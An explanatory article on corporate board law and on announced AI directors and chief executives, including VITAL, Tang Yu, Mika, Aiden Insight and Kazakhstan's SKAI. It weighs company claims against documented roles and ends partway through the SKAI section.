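# AI systems as company directors and chief executives

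## What do directors and chief executives decide, and who holds them to account?

A director is a member of a company's board, which has the final say over the company's management and is legally accountable for it. A chief executive is the most senior of the company's officers, the managers who run the business under the board's authority. In 2014 a venture capital firm in Hong Kong claimed to have given an AI system a board seat and a vote on investments, and several companies have since announced AI directors or chief executives. In *The Impact of AI and New Technologies on Corporate Governance and Regulation* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Petrin describes that case and later ones, including an Indian organisation that named ChatGPT its chief executive, and warns that such stories are often overstated. Meanwhile, many human directors and executives use AI to help with their work.

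The significance of an announcement that an AI system has become a director or chief executive depends on the powers that go with the post. Company law set most of those powers long before anyone proposed giving them to a machine, and the details differ between countries. Delaware's law is especially important because most large American companies register there, wherever they do business.

### From the shareholders to the chief executive

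Companies have boards because investors often leave it to others to spend their money. INSEAD Knowledge's *A Revolution in Governance* traces boards to medieval merchant guilds and the age of sail, when investors in companies such as the British East India Company wanted some safeguard over trade in distant ports.

Shareholders elect the directors, normally with one vote per share. Under the traditional American rule, called plurality voting, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed candidate can be elected with a single vote. A growing number of companies now require a majority, according to the legal text *Functions And Powers Of Directors*. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the holders of a majority of the shares can also remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. The main exception is for boards whose members serve staggered terms,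 where shareholders need a cause, such as misconduct, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (Sadowsky, 2026) describes a large American financial institution that announced in January 2026 that it would drop its outside proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how to vote, and let an internal AI system guide its votes.

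Between elections, the board holds power. Under the Delaware Code, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its directors, unless the charter provides otherwise. The words "under the direction of" matter most, because a board that meets six or ten times a year cannot run a company itself. It appoints a chief executive to run the company day to day, and supervises. This is delegation, which means handing a decision to someone else rather than taking advice and deciding oneself. The board can usually take back what it delegates, and its strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive.

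Boards normally keep for themselves decisions about the chief executive's appointment and pay, new share issues, dividends, the annual accounts, and any deal large enough to change the company. Shareholders usually also have to vote on a merger or a sale of substantially all the assets. Under the Delaware Code, a board may delegate nearly all its powers to a committee of directors. But in companies formed since July 1996, the committee cannot change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or approve any step that the statute also puts to a shareholder vote, except the election or removal of directors.

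Surveys of working time fit this division of labour. Petrin cites one by the consultancy McKinsey in which directors spent 27 per cent of their time on strategy, 20 per cent on performance management, 13 per cent on organisation, culture and talent, and 12 per cent on investments and mergers. In an Accenture survey across 14 countries, managers below board level spent 53 per cent of their time on administrative coordination and control and only 10 per cent on strategy and innovation. From these figures Petrin estimates that judgement, rather than routine administration, takes up more than 70 per cent of a director's work and less than half of a manager's. The estimate for directors is uncertain because it assumes that at least half of the hours spent on matters like risk and compliance call for judgement. It is harder to dispute that directors' work involves more judgement than managers'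 work, which makes directors harder to replace with software than middle managers.

The shareholders' power to dismiss directors can conflict with the directors' power to dismiss the chief executive. The Delaware judge Laster (2013) decided one such case, *Klaassen v. Allegro*. Eldon Klaassen was chief executive of Allegro Development and controlled most of the shareholder votes. The board replaced him with Raymond Hood. Klaassen then used his votes to sign a written consent that purported to remove two directors and fill three seats, and he asked the court to declare that he was still chief executive. The courts rejected that claim because they found he had gone along with his dismissal before contesting it.

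### How a board reaches a decision

A board makes decisions collectively, so no single director, including the chair, can decide for the company unless the others have given them that power. Before a meeting, the chair sets the agenda, usually with the chief executive, and managers write a paper on each item. At a big company, these papers can run to hundreds of pages in total. The directors read them, meet, question the managers, and then either vote or let the chair declare that they all agree.

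A minority of a company's directors can make decisions that bind it. By default in Delaware, a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, is a majority of all the directors, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five make a quorum and three of those five can bind the company. The bylaws may lower the quorum to a third, in which case three directors can meet and two can decide. A company can also set higher thresholds, and its charter can give some directors more votes than others. If a founder has five votes and four colleagues have one each, the founder can outvote the other four combined.

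A tie defeats a motion under the Delaware rule, since half is not a majority. In Britain the chair can often break a tie, because the model articles, a standard rulebook that applies to private companies unless they write their own, give the chair a second, casting vote. If a director stands to gain from a deal, the Delaware Code lets the company protect the deal from legal challenge by having a majority of the directors with no stake in it approve it once they know the facts. When most of the board has a stake, that approval has to come from a committee of at least two disinterested directors.

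Directors may join a meeting by telephone or video as long as everyone can hear everyone else. In Delaware they may also act without a meeting, but only if all of them consent in writing or electronically, whereas a vote at a meeting needs only a majority. A director can sign this consent up to 60 days before it takes effect. Some countries outside the United States allow absentee voting, in which directors send in ballots and a majority is enough. Either way, someone has to keep minutes, the official record of the proceedings. Minutes generally include the decision and some of the reasons, but a later reader can seldom tell from them who persuaded the others.

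Much of what influences a board's vote happens before or around it. eWeek's *Using AI for Board Tasks ‘Completely Bypasses the Chair’s Strategic Thinking’* reports the argument that a chair shapes the board's conclusions by summing up the discussion. Board papers matter at least as much, and they come from the managers the board supervises. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, treat this as a structural weakness because directors depend almost wholly on management for operational data and market news. An article from the business publisher Cutter cites a study that found a gap between the information directors consider important to performance and the figures they get.

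### The duties of loyalty and care

A director is a fiduciary, which a Lumen Learning textbook defines as a person who holds power for another's benefit. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Directors break this duty if they secretly own a building and vote for the company to buy it at an inflated price. The duty of care requires them to prepare, ask questions and decide with the attention reasonably expected of someone in the post. A director can break it by doing nothing. *Getting on Board with Robots* (2019) quotes the Lord Chancellor of England, who held in 1742 that directors could be guilty of "acts of commission or omission". He also thought it unjust to condemn them merely because a decision had turned out badly.

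That reluctance survives as the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess an honest and informed decision by directors who had no personal stake in it. Katja Langenbucher's *Ownership and Trust* presents the rule as one side of a bargain in which the law expects directors to take full ownership of their decisions and, in return, trusts their judgment. The law also lets directors rely in good faith, within limits, on what officers, employees and carefully chosen experts tell them.

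Shareholders enforce these duties mainly through the derivative action, a lawsuit they bring on the company's behalf against its own directors or officers, with any damages going to the company. Petrin lists other routes (securities litigation, tort claims, regulators, criminal prosecution) and notes that successful actions against managers are infrequent and difficult in many countries. Courts can also bar people from serving as directors. Under Britain's Company Directors Disqualification Act of 1986, a court must disqualify a director of an insolvent company for two to fifteen years if it finds that director unfit. Shareholders can vote out a director, and a board can dismiss a chief executive, simply because they have lost confidence in that person, so removal is probably the sanction executives have most reason to worry about. All these remedies depend on the person having savings, a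 reputation or liberty to lose. Petrin describes the system as "geared towards limiting personal transgressions".

### Where an AI system can sit

An AI system can enter a boardroom in four positions, which differ considerably in how much the other people there know about it. It can be a tool that one director uses. She might give the board papers to a chatbot, ask for the weak points in the sales forecast, and raise them at the meeting as her own questions. Her colleagues may never find out. A chief executive can do the same, and in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) use an economic model to show how this could affect the board. A chief executive with a private AI adviser needs the directors' advice less and so has less reason to share information with them. Companies in the model respond by making their boards less independent, which encourages the chief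 executive to share more but also makes the chief executive harder to remove. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that even this limited use of AI could weaken the board's supervision of the chief executive.

A system can instead advise the whole board, so that all the directors see the same output and can argue about it openly. Bana and Julka give the example of Alice Ing, a virtual adviser that the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales appointed in 2024. A board observer attends the meetings but has no vote and none of a director's duties. Investors in start-ups often send human observers, and International Holding Company of Abu Dhabi announced an AI one, Aiden Insight, in 2024. A voting member's vote counts towards the majority like any other. Delaware rules this out for AI by requiring every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, but Kazakhstan's sovereign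 wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system a vote in 2025.

An AI member with an equal vote may still have less influence on the discussion. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) formed ten committees, each with two English teachers and an AI member, to rank three school essays. The AI member scored the essays with a machine-learning model, explained its ranking, took part in the discussion and cast one of the three votes. The teachers valued its objectivity, but it stayed in a secondary role because it could not take in their points or keep up with the argument. These limits came partly from the set-up, in which a hidden human operator directed the AI's questions and answers by fixed rules. Current systems hold a conversation far better.

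Lawyers tend to classify AI's possible roles by who holds the right to decide. Petrin (2020) argues in *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* that companies can move from software that recommends expert decisions, which is already common, to software that makes them by itself. Zheng and colleagues quote Petrin's names for the three stages of this shift. "Assisted AI" makes suggestions and leaves every decision to humans, "advisory AI" decides jointly with them, and "autonomous AI" decides alone.

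Writers who use nearly the same scale define its "advisory" level differently. Zhao's *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Decisions*, which credits the underlying classification to Anand Rao, says that at this level the humans may decide alone or jointly with the AI. Floris Mertens's *When Machines Call the Shots* (2023), published on a Duke University blog, calls the middle stage "augmented" and gives the AI no decision rights of its own there. An AI director with one vote among eight humans would therefore count as advisory in Petrin's scheme, although it does more than advise, and as autonomous in Mertens's, although the humans can always outvote it.

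Petrin (2019), in *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that boards will end up as "fused boards", in which a single system replaces all the directors and eventually takes over the managers' work too. Petrin reasons that boards exist largely to monitor managers who might serve themselves, and that well-programmed software would need much less monitoring.

### Nominal and effective authority

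Under any of these arrangements, one party can hold the right to decide while another makes the decisions. Nominal authority is the formal right to decide, conferred by a title, a statute or a company charter. Effective authority is the power to determine what happens in practice, whoever holds the title. The distinction is much older than AI. *Functions And Powers Of Directors* reflects it by describing officers as carrying out policies that "supposedly" come from the board.

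Suppose a company's founder is its chief executive, sits on its board and owns 60 per cent of its shares. The founder wants to buy a smaller rival. The founder's staff write the proposal, and the six other directors receive it three days before the meeting. They ask a few questions and approve the purchase, as they have approved every proposal for ten years. Legally, the board made this decision. It had the power to refuse, and its members may be held to account for the price if they never examined it. But the founder decided in practice, because the founder supplied the information and had enough votes to replace any director who objected.

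Directors can end up in that position because they have other jobs and limited time, not because they are timid or lazy. Best Lawyers gives the example of Tesla, whose directors, on top of their other obligations, would have had to read closely the thousands of tweets that Elon Musk, the chief executive, posts in a year.

A long run of unanimous votes also doesn't prove that a board is a rubber stamp. The proposals may have been good, or the founder may have quietly dropped those the directors would have resisted. To tell, one would have to know what happens when the founder and the board disagree, which outsiders rarely see. In Klaassen's case, the directors dismissed him even though he had the votes to replace them.

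## Which companies have announced an AI director or chief executive, and what did the system do?

AI appointments at six companies became well known, starting with the one that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm, announced in 2014. Tieto and Salesforce later gave software a place among their managers, NetDragon and Dictador appointed AI chief executives, and International Holding Company appointed an AI board observer. Most of what is known about these systems comes from the companies, nearly all of which had something to promote. Their statements are still useful, because executives who were asked what the system could decide often described a much more limited role than the announcement had suggested.

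### VITAL at Deep Knowledge Ventures

Deep Knowledge Ventures invested in young biotechnology companies, especially those working on age-related disease and regenerative medicine (repairing or replacing damaged tissue). On 13 May 2014 it announced the appointment of a program called VITAL (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences). The firm issued two press releases with different wording. In one, quoted on a blog for corporate lawyers by Romanek (2014) in *Talk About Board Diversity! An Artificial Intelligence Director!*, the firm acknowledged the program "as an equal member of its Board of Directors". In the other, *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014), the partners gave the software "an equal vote on investment decisions" as a signal of their long-term goal, a program that could allocate a portfolio by itself.

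The firm described VITAL as a machine learning program, which finds patterns in past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. It searched databases of life-science companies for trends in how they raised money and predicted which would be successful investments. Version 1.0 covered only regenerative medicine and sorted companies by technology, target disease and place in the industry. According to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*, the program also scanned companies' clinical trials, intellectual property and previous funding rounds.

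Andrew Garazha, an analyst at Aging Analytics, the British agency that supplied the program, admitted that data on these things were not always public. His programmers worked around the gaps with fuzzy logic, which lets a program treat a statement such as "this company has strong patents" as partly true. Fuzzy logic is a reasonable way to score companies on thin evidence, but people usually have to choose the factors and how much weight each gets. Charles Groome of Deep Knowledge Ventures told Business Insider, "It's not what you'd call AI at this stage". The media scholar Nick Dyer-Witheford later called version 1.0 a "basic algorithm".

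Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's senior partner, explained the procedure in emails to Governance Intelligence for *Appointing AI to your board* (2014). The board, headed by Kaminskiy, consisted of five anonymous partners, wealthy individuals from Hong Kong, Britain, China and Russia. The partners chose what VITAL considered, which might be a particular type of company. They received its analysis before making any investment decision and could put questions to the program, although Kaminskiy conceded that its language was still some way from natural speech. The program therefore could not follow the partners' discussion of its results.

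In remarks reprinted in 33rd Square's *AI Program Appointed to Board of Directors of V.C. Company* (2014), Kaminskiy also said that the firm called VITAL an equal member because the partners would discuss its analysis first at every meeting and treat it as "probably the most important one". That explanation covers only how much weight the five partners planned to give the analysis, but Business Insider reported that VITAL would also be the board's sixth member and vote on each investment like the others. Nobody explained how the program would turn a score into a yes or a no, or what would happen if the partners split three to two against it. Four of the five partners stayed anonymous, so outsiders could ask only the firm's own spokesmen.

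Lawyers doubted that any of this made VITAL a director. Goyal, in *Hong Kong VC firm appoints AI to Board of Directors*, accepted that the program could vote on investments if the company's bylaws allowed it. But directors also have to oversee the firm, and VITAL was not designed to do that and could not take on a director's legal responsibilities. Hong Kong law did not recognise software as a director, so the firm could not legally make it one. Romanek thought the headline was "merely being cute" and asked why a board would need such a tool when management could use it and report the results. That would be a fair question about a large company, but at a fund where five partners choose the investments themselves, the board does much of what managers do elsewhere. The vote that Deep Knowledge Ventures announced covered only investments, not the accounts, conflicts of interest or the choice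 of who ran the firm.

The announcement was also a product launch. Aging Analytics had licensed the software to Deep Knowledge Ventures eight days earlier, on 5 May, and hoped to license it to other funds. Governance Intelligence traced the program to the Moscow Center for Biogerontology and Regenerative Medicine, which Kaminskiy had co-founded. Groome told Business Insider that the aim was "to draw attention" to the program's development into an independent decision maker. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, called the appointment "publicity hype". Michael Osborne, who works on machine learning at Oxford, thought it was a gimmick because a board member's core duties include talking to the other members, which VITAL could not do.

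Even if VITAL's appointment was a publicity stunt, the program may have affected where money went. Deep Knowledge Ventures named two investments that VITAL had already informed, in Pathway Pharmaceuticals of Hong Kong and InSilico Medicine of Baltimore. The two companies were partners, and both used software to match drugs to patients or diseases, so the investments were hardly independent tests of the program's judgement. The dates are also odd, because if the firm had the software only from 5 May, it completed both analyses in about a week. The partners may have had earlier access through Kaminskiy's Moscow centre, in which case the licence changed little.

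#### From a vote to a veto

Three years later, in a May 2017 interview with the Nikkei Asian Review, Kaminskiy described VITAL's position differently: "We treat it as a member of our board with observer status", meaning that it had no vote. He also said the partners had agreed not to make "positive investment decisions without corroboration by Vital". Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom* reproduces the interview. *Learning to love the bot* (Kahn, 2019) similarly reports Kaminskiy as saying that the program served mostly as a veto, and that the firm did not invest if the program spotted red flags.

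VITAL's veto as an observer gave it more power over any single deal than a member's vote would have, even though an observer formally ranks below an equal member. Five partners could outvote a sixth member, but under their own agreement they could not invest against VITAL's advice. The program could only block investments, and the partners could end the agreement behind its veto at any time.

The firm's analysts had identified more than 50 parameters for judging risk. As they worked through more companies, they found some patterns that predicted failure but not the patterns that made a company succeed, which is why a veto suited the program. Kaminskiy told the Nikkei that the fund would have gone under without VITAL, because it would have put money into "overhyped projects".

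Kaminskiy's claim that VITAL saved the fund money is hard to assess. According to Appier, around 96 per cent of drugs fail in clinical trials, so a program that rejected every proposal would be right nearly all the time, and a record of avoided failures proves little. To test the claim, one would need to know which companies the partners wanted but VITAL turned down, and what later became of them, but Kaminskiy named none. He may well be right, since a rule that forces enthusiastic investors to stop and check could save money even if the program was crude.

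Kaminskiy also said that the fund shifted its entire focus to longevity, the part of biotechnology concerned with ageing, because VITAL's analysis showed better odds there. If so, the software influenced the firm's strategy as well as its individual purchases. But the firm already described itself in its May 2014 announcement as a fund for therapies against age-related disease, so VITAL seems at most to have narrowed an interest that the partners had before they appointed it. Kaminskiy's account of the program's origin also changed. In the 2014 account it came from Moscow by way of Aging Analytics, but by 2017 he said that the firm's own newly acquired team of data specialists had created it.

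Aging Analytics, a company registered in Bristol, was dissolved in 2017. At the time, Kaminskiy was promising that VITAL 2.0 would arrive in the second half of that year and would also analyze scientific papers, patent applications and the biographies of a company's staff. Kahn found that by September 2019 Deep Knowledge Ventures had changed its focus and no longer used the algorithm.

Claims about VITAL nevertheless kept growing. In 2017 Kaminskiy had said that it helped the board make more logical decisions, which leaves the decisions to the board. In March 2019 Australia's chief scientist, Alan Finkel, called the experiment a success and told a conference of company directors that "Vital is still on the board", with its successor waiting to take over, according to AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence*. In August Landenberger (2019), in *At the crossroads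 of people and technology*, reported that the firm said VITAL had made better decisions than its human colleagues.

### Seats among the managers: Alicia T and Einstein

In 2016, Tieto, a Finnish information technology company, appointed an AI system called Alicia T to the leadership team of Data-Driven Businesses, a new unit that developed services based on customers' data. In a later statement about healthcare, Tieto (2017) said it had appointed the system "to study the effects of truly data-driven decision-making". The appointment was therefore an experiment, and it also advertised the unit's services. A person, Ari Järvelä, headed the unit, and Tieto did not name any decision that the system had made or changed.

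Alicia T belonged to the management of one new unit at Tieto, at least two levels below the board of directors, so even a full vote there would not have counted in the board's decisions. Some later accounts mistakenly put it on the board or say that it managed the listed company. The confusion is understandable because Tieto also had a Leadership Team, which ran the whole company under the board. When Tieto (2018) appointed Markus Suomi to that team as chief technology officer, it issued a stock exchange release describing his qualifications and career.

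Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the American company Salesforce, used its AI software, Einstein, at his Monday staff meeting, though later accounts have wrongly placed it on a board of directors. Business Insider's *How Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff uses artificial intelligence to end internal politics* quotes his description of the arrangement to financial analysts in May 2017. Twenty or thirty senior executives would report on their regions and products. Benioff then consulted one more "executive", a forecasting tool called Einstein Guidance that Salesforce had not yet released to customers. The tool estimated how far the quarter's sales would exceed or fall short of expectations, and showed where the company was strong or weak. In each of the previous three quarters, it had also identified an executive who needed attention.

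At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018, Benioff said Einstein had predicted that an executive in Europe would miss a sales target and had identified the problems behind the shortfall, and that the executive was upset (Meyer, 2018, *An AI Bot Named Einstein Critiques Salesforce Execs Every Week*). He told the same audience that the software's place at the table was "kind of an empty chair" (IBTimes UK).

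Benioff spoke as if Einstein had listened to the executives' discussion and then given its view. Business Insider thought this unlikely, because the tool built its forecasts from data stored in Salesforce's own applications. In that case, the discussion would not have affected its output. The reliance on stored data also weakens Benioff's claim that Einstein "comes with no bias", because sales staff enter much of the data in such applications and can be too hopeful about their deals when they do.

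Einstein held no formal position and had no vote, and Benioff could ignore it. It may still have affected the company more than some systems with grander titles. Benioff complained that executives at staff meetings tell a chief executive what they want him to believe, and the forecast gave him something to check them against. Showing an executive's shortfall to thirty colleagues puts pressure on that executive even if the software can't vote. But Benioff still held the power, since he chose when to consult the tool and what to do about the answer, and a tool that exposes subordinates probably strengthens the person who controls it. He also had an interest in telling the story, because Salesforce was selling Einstein to other companies.

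### Tang Yu, rotating chief executive

In 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Hong Kong-listed Chinese developer of online games, named Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary, Fujian NetDragon Websoft. A rotating chief executive is normally one of several people who hold the post in turn. The company described Tang Yu as an AI-powered virtual humanoid robot. It is an animated figure on a screen, which employees can talk to, combined with software that handles office procedures. The company had already given it the title of vice president in 2018.

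A few months after the appointment, Cheng (2022) reported in *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed firm* that the "AI team" that included Tang Yu had helped with more than 300,000 pending matters, sent almost 500,000 reminders and early warnings, and completed about 1,300 internal rewards and demerits. The team also managed 90 per cent of the company's reviews of leave requests. If the data showed that an employee was working longer hours or performing less well, Tang Yu would talk to that person and send a report to the employee's leaders.

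An employee has reason to regard the software as a boss if it rejects their leave request or gives them a demerit. NetDragon may have delegated real decisions in these matters, though Cheng does not make clear how many of them a person checked or who wrote the rules. But approving leave is routine administration, which is much more limited than running a company. Yu Le, the head of NetDragon's digital human programme, told Cheng that Tang Yu, despite its title of chief executive, still needed a long period of data collection before it could learn and make decisions independently.

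In April 2024 NetDragon (2024) still called Tang Yu its rotating chief executive, now "of organizational affairs and strategic execution", when the system won an industry prize for China's best virtual employee of the year. The company again credited the system and its team with over 300,000 approval forms and nearly 500,000 reminders, almost the same figures it gave in December 2022. Either the yearly volume of work barely changed or the company reused old numbers. It added that the team trained more than 40,000 colleagues a year. At the same event, a NetDragon vice president spoke about the uses of digital humans, a technology in which the company had a commercial interest.

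Neither account says Tang Yu could sign contracts for the subsidiary, appoint its managers or spend its money, and NetDragon's human chairman, Liu Dejian, remained in place above it. Some retellings overstated the role. Cheng described Tang Yu as chief executive of the listed parent company. EqualOcean's *NetDragon Websoft Named A Humanoid Robot as Its CEO* correctly named the subsidiary, but described Tang Yu as a fully functional executive in charge of a 10-billion-dollar organisation.

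An academic comparison of AI chief executives by Skubis and Wodarski (2024) goes further and credits Tang Yu with significantly improving the company's stock market value. The shares are the parent company's, and their price depends on its games, its other businesses and the market as a whole. Crediting the software with a rise would require showing that the shares did better than they would have without it, and separating any effect of its work from the effect of the publicity. Faster approval of leave forms is not an obvious reason for the share price to rise much. Skubis and Wodarski's finding that the system needs human oversight is better supported.

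### Mika, the robot at Dictador

Dictador, a rum producer with operations in Poland and Colombia, also announced an AI chief executive in 2022, a robot called Mika. Hanson Robotics built Mika as a more advanced version of Sophia, a humanoid robot made famous by television interviews. According to Foodservice and Hospitality's report of the announcement, Dictador hired "the world's first AI robot as its CEO" and made it the company's "official face". Mika would also be a board member responsible for a project called the Arthouse Spirits DAO and for communicating with its members.

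A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members jointly hold assets and make decisions about them through software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. This one had a treasury of rare rums worth more than 50 million dollars. The announcement described a project for Mika and an audience to talk to, but it did not mention any authority to buy or sell the rum.

Fortune (2023) reported that humans still made significant decisions at Dictador, such as hiring and firing, and that the robot Mika's main work was to choose artists to design bottles. According to Business Insider, Marek Szoldrowski, the president of Dictador Europe, told Reuters that human executives would make the company's major decisions. He also insisted that Mika was "definitely, in fact, CEO", in an interview that MaltaCEOs.mt quotes. These two statements cannot both be true in the usual sense of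 "CEO", because a chief executive's job is mostly to make or lead the company's major decisions.

Other descriptions were more cautious. ABS-CBN's *Meet AI robot Mika, 'experimental CEO' of drinks company* called Mika an "experimental CEO" and asked whether the robot could dismiss a human colleague. Fox Business' *'Mika' becomes world's first AI human-like robot CEO* described Mika as a research project of Hanson Robotics and Dictador, despite its headline. Szoldrowski denied that the appointment was merely a publicity opportunity, citing the robot's "data-driven capabilities".

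Mika's answers to interviewers included the claim that it was "on 24/7, ready to make executive decisions". Either someone wrote that line or the software generated it, and Dictador was happy for the public to hear it, but it is not evidence of what the robot did at work.

On its promotional page *Mika*, Dictador credits the robot with market analysis that makes limited editions more desirable, citing a rum called Game Changer Lilac as an example. The claim would be easier to judge if Dictador had described what the analysis recommended and what staff would have done without it. The choice of artists is the most specific task on record. It has some commercial importance for a company that sells expensive bottles to collectors, but a marketing manager or an outside designer could make that choice without holding any office in the company.

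### Aiden Insight, board observer

On 26 February 2024, the Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company (IHC, 2024) announced that an AI system called Aiden Insight would attend its board meetings "as a non-voting observer". IHC was the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, worth about 238 billion dollars, when Fortune (2024) reported the plan. It was far bigger and more closely regulated than Deep Knowledge Ventures, and it described its system's role more carefully. The Emirati AI company G42 was developing Aiden Insight with Microsoft. The system's duties would include data analysis, risk assessment, support for strategic planning, and monitoring of ethics and compliance.

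Headlines promoted it anyway. Free Press Journal's *IHC Abu Dhabi Appoints First AI-Powered Board Member In The GCC* (2024) gives the correct position, an observer, in the article under that title. (The GCC, or Gulf Cooperation Council, is a group of six Arab states.)

Aiden Insight attended its first board meeting on 6 May 2024. IHC (2024) said the next day that the directors had received an analysis of the company's performance and sources of revenue, suggestions for raising revenue, and a plan to cut costs. According to Finance Middle East's *AI board observers can boost investor confidence through data-driven decisions*, the system uses machine learning to look for patterns in financial reports and market data and make predictions, then presents the results in ordinary language with a synthetic voice. IHC runs the system in its own data centre in the Emirates to keep control of the company's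 information.

The most detailed record of its advice concerns the board meeting on the third quarter of 2024. In November IHC (2024) published six recommendations:

- set up a task force to collect money that customers owed
- document transactions more thoroughly, because large acquisitions carried legal and financial risks
- use AI more widely in the legal, personnel, purchasing and finance departments
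- invest in fast-growing sectors such as property and technology, and restructure weak subsidiaries
- go ahead with buying back 1.8 billion dirhams' worth of the company's own shares (about 490 million US dollars)
- refinance expensive debt

These are familiar subjects for a board, though some are uncomfortable for management, since companies rarely publish advice to document their acquisitions better. Most of the list could apply to almost any fast-growing conglomerate, and the recommendation to use more AI came from an AI company's product. The share purchase was part of a larger 5 billion dirham buyback programme, so the system was supporting a plan that people had probably already drawn up.

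IHC did not report which of the six recommendations the directors accepted, or whether any director had opposed a proposal before the system recommended it. In November the company still described carrying out the recommendations as a future task. Its chief executive, Syed Basar Shueb, said that Aiden Insight was "not only analyzing our financial trajectory, but also helping to shape it". Peter Abraam, the chief strategy officer, was more cautious, telling Finance Middle East that the system had helped the company make quick decisions but must not replace human judgement.

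IHC also claimed that the system's contributions stayed objective and "purely data-driven" because it had no vote. Having no vote limits what the system can do, but it does not make its analysis less biased. Abraam acknowledged that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can take on biases from their training data or algorithms. IHC's remedy was to prepare the data carefully, audit the algorithms and have people oversee the system continuously.

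An AI observer that reads the company's figures directly could give the directors a source of information besides their managers. But if managers prepare the data and supervise the model, they also influence the information the board gets from it. Aiden Insight would be a much better check on management if the directors, or someone who answered only to them, controlled what went into it.

IHC did not give its system a vote, but Samruk-Kazyna announced one for its own system, SKAI, in 2025. Of the six appointments here, only VITAL's came with a reported vote on a company's board, and three years later its owners described it as an observer.

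| System | Title announced | Legal office | Vote | Documented decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL, 2014 | Equal member of the board; later an observer | None | Announced in 2014; later a veto by agreement of the partners | Informed two investments; the firm named no rejected company |
| Alicia T, 2016 | Member of a business unit's leadership team | None | None on the company's board | None named |
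| Einstein, by 2017 | None; a place at the chief executive's staff meeting | None | None | Sales forecasts and warnings about executives |
| Tang Yu, 2022 | Rotating chief executive of a subsidiary | None documented | None announced | Leave reviews, approvals, rewards and demerits, as part of an AI team |
| Mika, 2022 | Chief executive; board member for one project | None documented | None documented | Choice of artists for bottles |
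| Aiden Insight, 2024 | Board observer | None | None | Published recommendations; no record of which ones the board adopted |

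## What happened when Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI a board vote?

On 26 September 2025, Kazakhstan's government elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as a voting member of the full board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The government is the sole shareholder of the fund, a holding company with interests in oil and gas, uranium, railways, power and telecommunications. The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna* puts the fund's assets under management at about 88 billion dollars at the end of 2025. This case is much better documented than the earlier ones. The fund publishes long annual reports and notifies the stock exchange when its board changes, so outsiders can compare the announcement with later documents. Those documents include attendance figures but not individual votes, so outsiders can't tell how SKAI voted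 on anything.

### How SKAI got its seat

The government controls this board more tightly than the shareholders of most large companies control theirs. The prime minister chairs it, and the government elects the other members and appoints the chief executive. On 25 September 2025 the government removed Kanat Sharlapayev, an aide to the president, leaving six directors, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). SKAI became the seventh member the next day. The other six were Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov, the fund's chief executive Nurlan Zhakupov, and four independent directors, who are supposed to have no ties to the company that could affect their judgement.

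The fund presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev on 2 October at Digital Bridge, a technology forum in Astana. Its press release, *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025), described SKAI as the region's first "digital independent member" of a board with voting rights. Zhakupov said that "technology and people are starting to make decisions together". But Khodjayev (2025) reported in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights* that SKAI would join the next meeting "under a testing regime".

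The appointment suited two of President Tokayev's aims. He had ordered a review of the fund in January 2022 after years of public criticism, and in September 2025 he gave himself three years to make Kazakhstan a "digital country". The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that the fund was trying to serve both aims. IT specialists who spoke to the same outlet dismissed the appointment as a publicity stunt, although one thought a system trained on well-organised data could be useful. The timing, six days before a forum that the president attended, supports the sceptics. But the government also held a formal election, which a company doesn't need for publicity and which raised legal questions that a press release alone would have avoided.

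### The model and what went into it

SKAI is based on Alem LLM, a large language model that specialises in Kazakh. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that Kazakhstan created the model with the AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee, and that its developers claim it handles Kazakh better than ChatGPT or Gemini. Skill in Kazakh is useful for reading the fund's documents, but it is weak evidence of how well a model can judge an investment.

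The system runs in a closed network on Al-Farabium, a supercomputer that belongs to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies. The fund cites security as the reason, since the arrangement keeps board papers inside the country. One of the fund's directors therefore depends on a machine run by a company the fund oversees. The fund's rules require directors to declare any conflict of interest and not vote on the matter. It is not public whether SKAI abstains when the board discusses Kazakhtelecom.

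According to the government's account of the first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), the fund uploaded all the board's documents since 2008 and trained SKAI on them. Training normally means using examples to adjust a model's internal settings, but people also use the word loosely for giving a finished model an archive to search, and the fund has not explained which it did. A model that searches an archive can cite the past decision it relies on, while one trained on past decisions tends to repeat their pattern. The board's papers record what earlier directors approved, but not whether they were right.

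SKAI is also the name of a much larger project. The digitalisation appendix to Samruk-Kazyna's Russian-language annual report, *Годовой Отчет за 2025 год*, describes an SKAI "ecosystem" of AI assistants for managers in seven areas, including procurement, finance and risk, along with a data store that collects production figures from the fund's companies. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, more than 35 such assistants are already in use, and the fund wants managers to make up to 70 per cent of decisions with AI support within two years.

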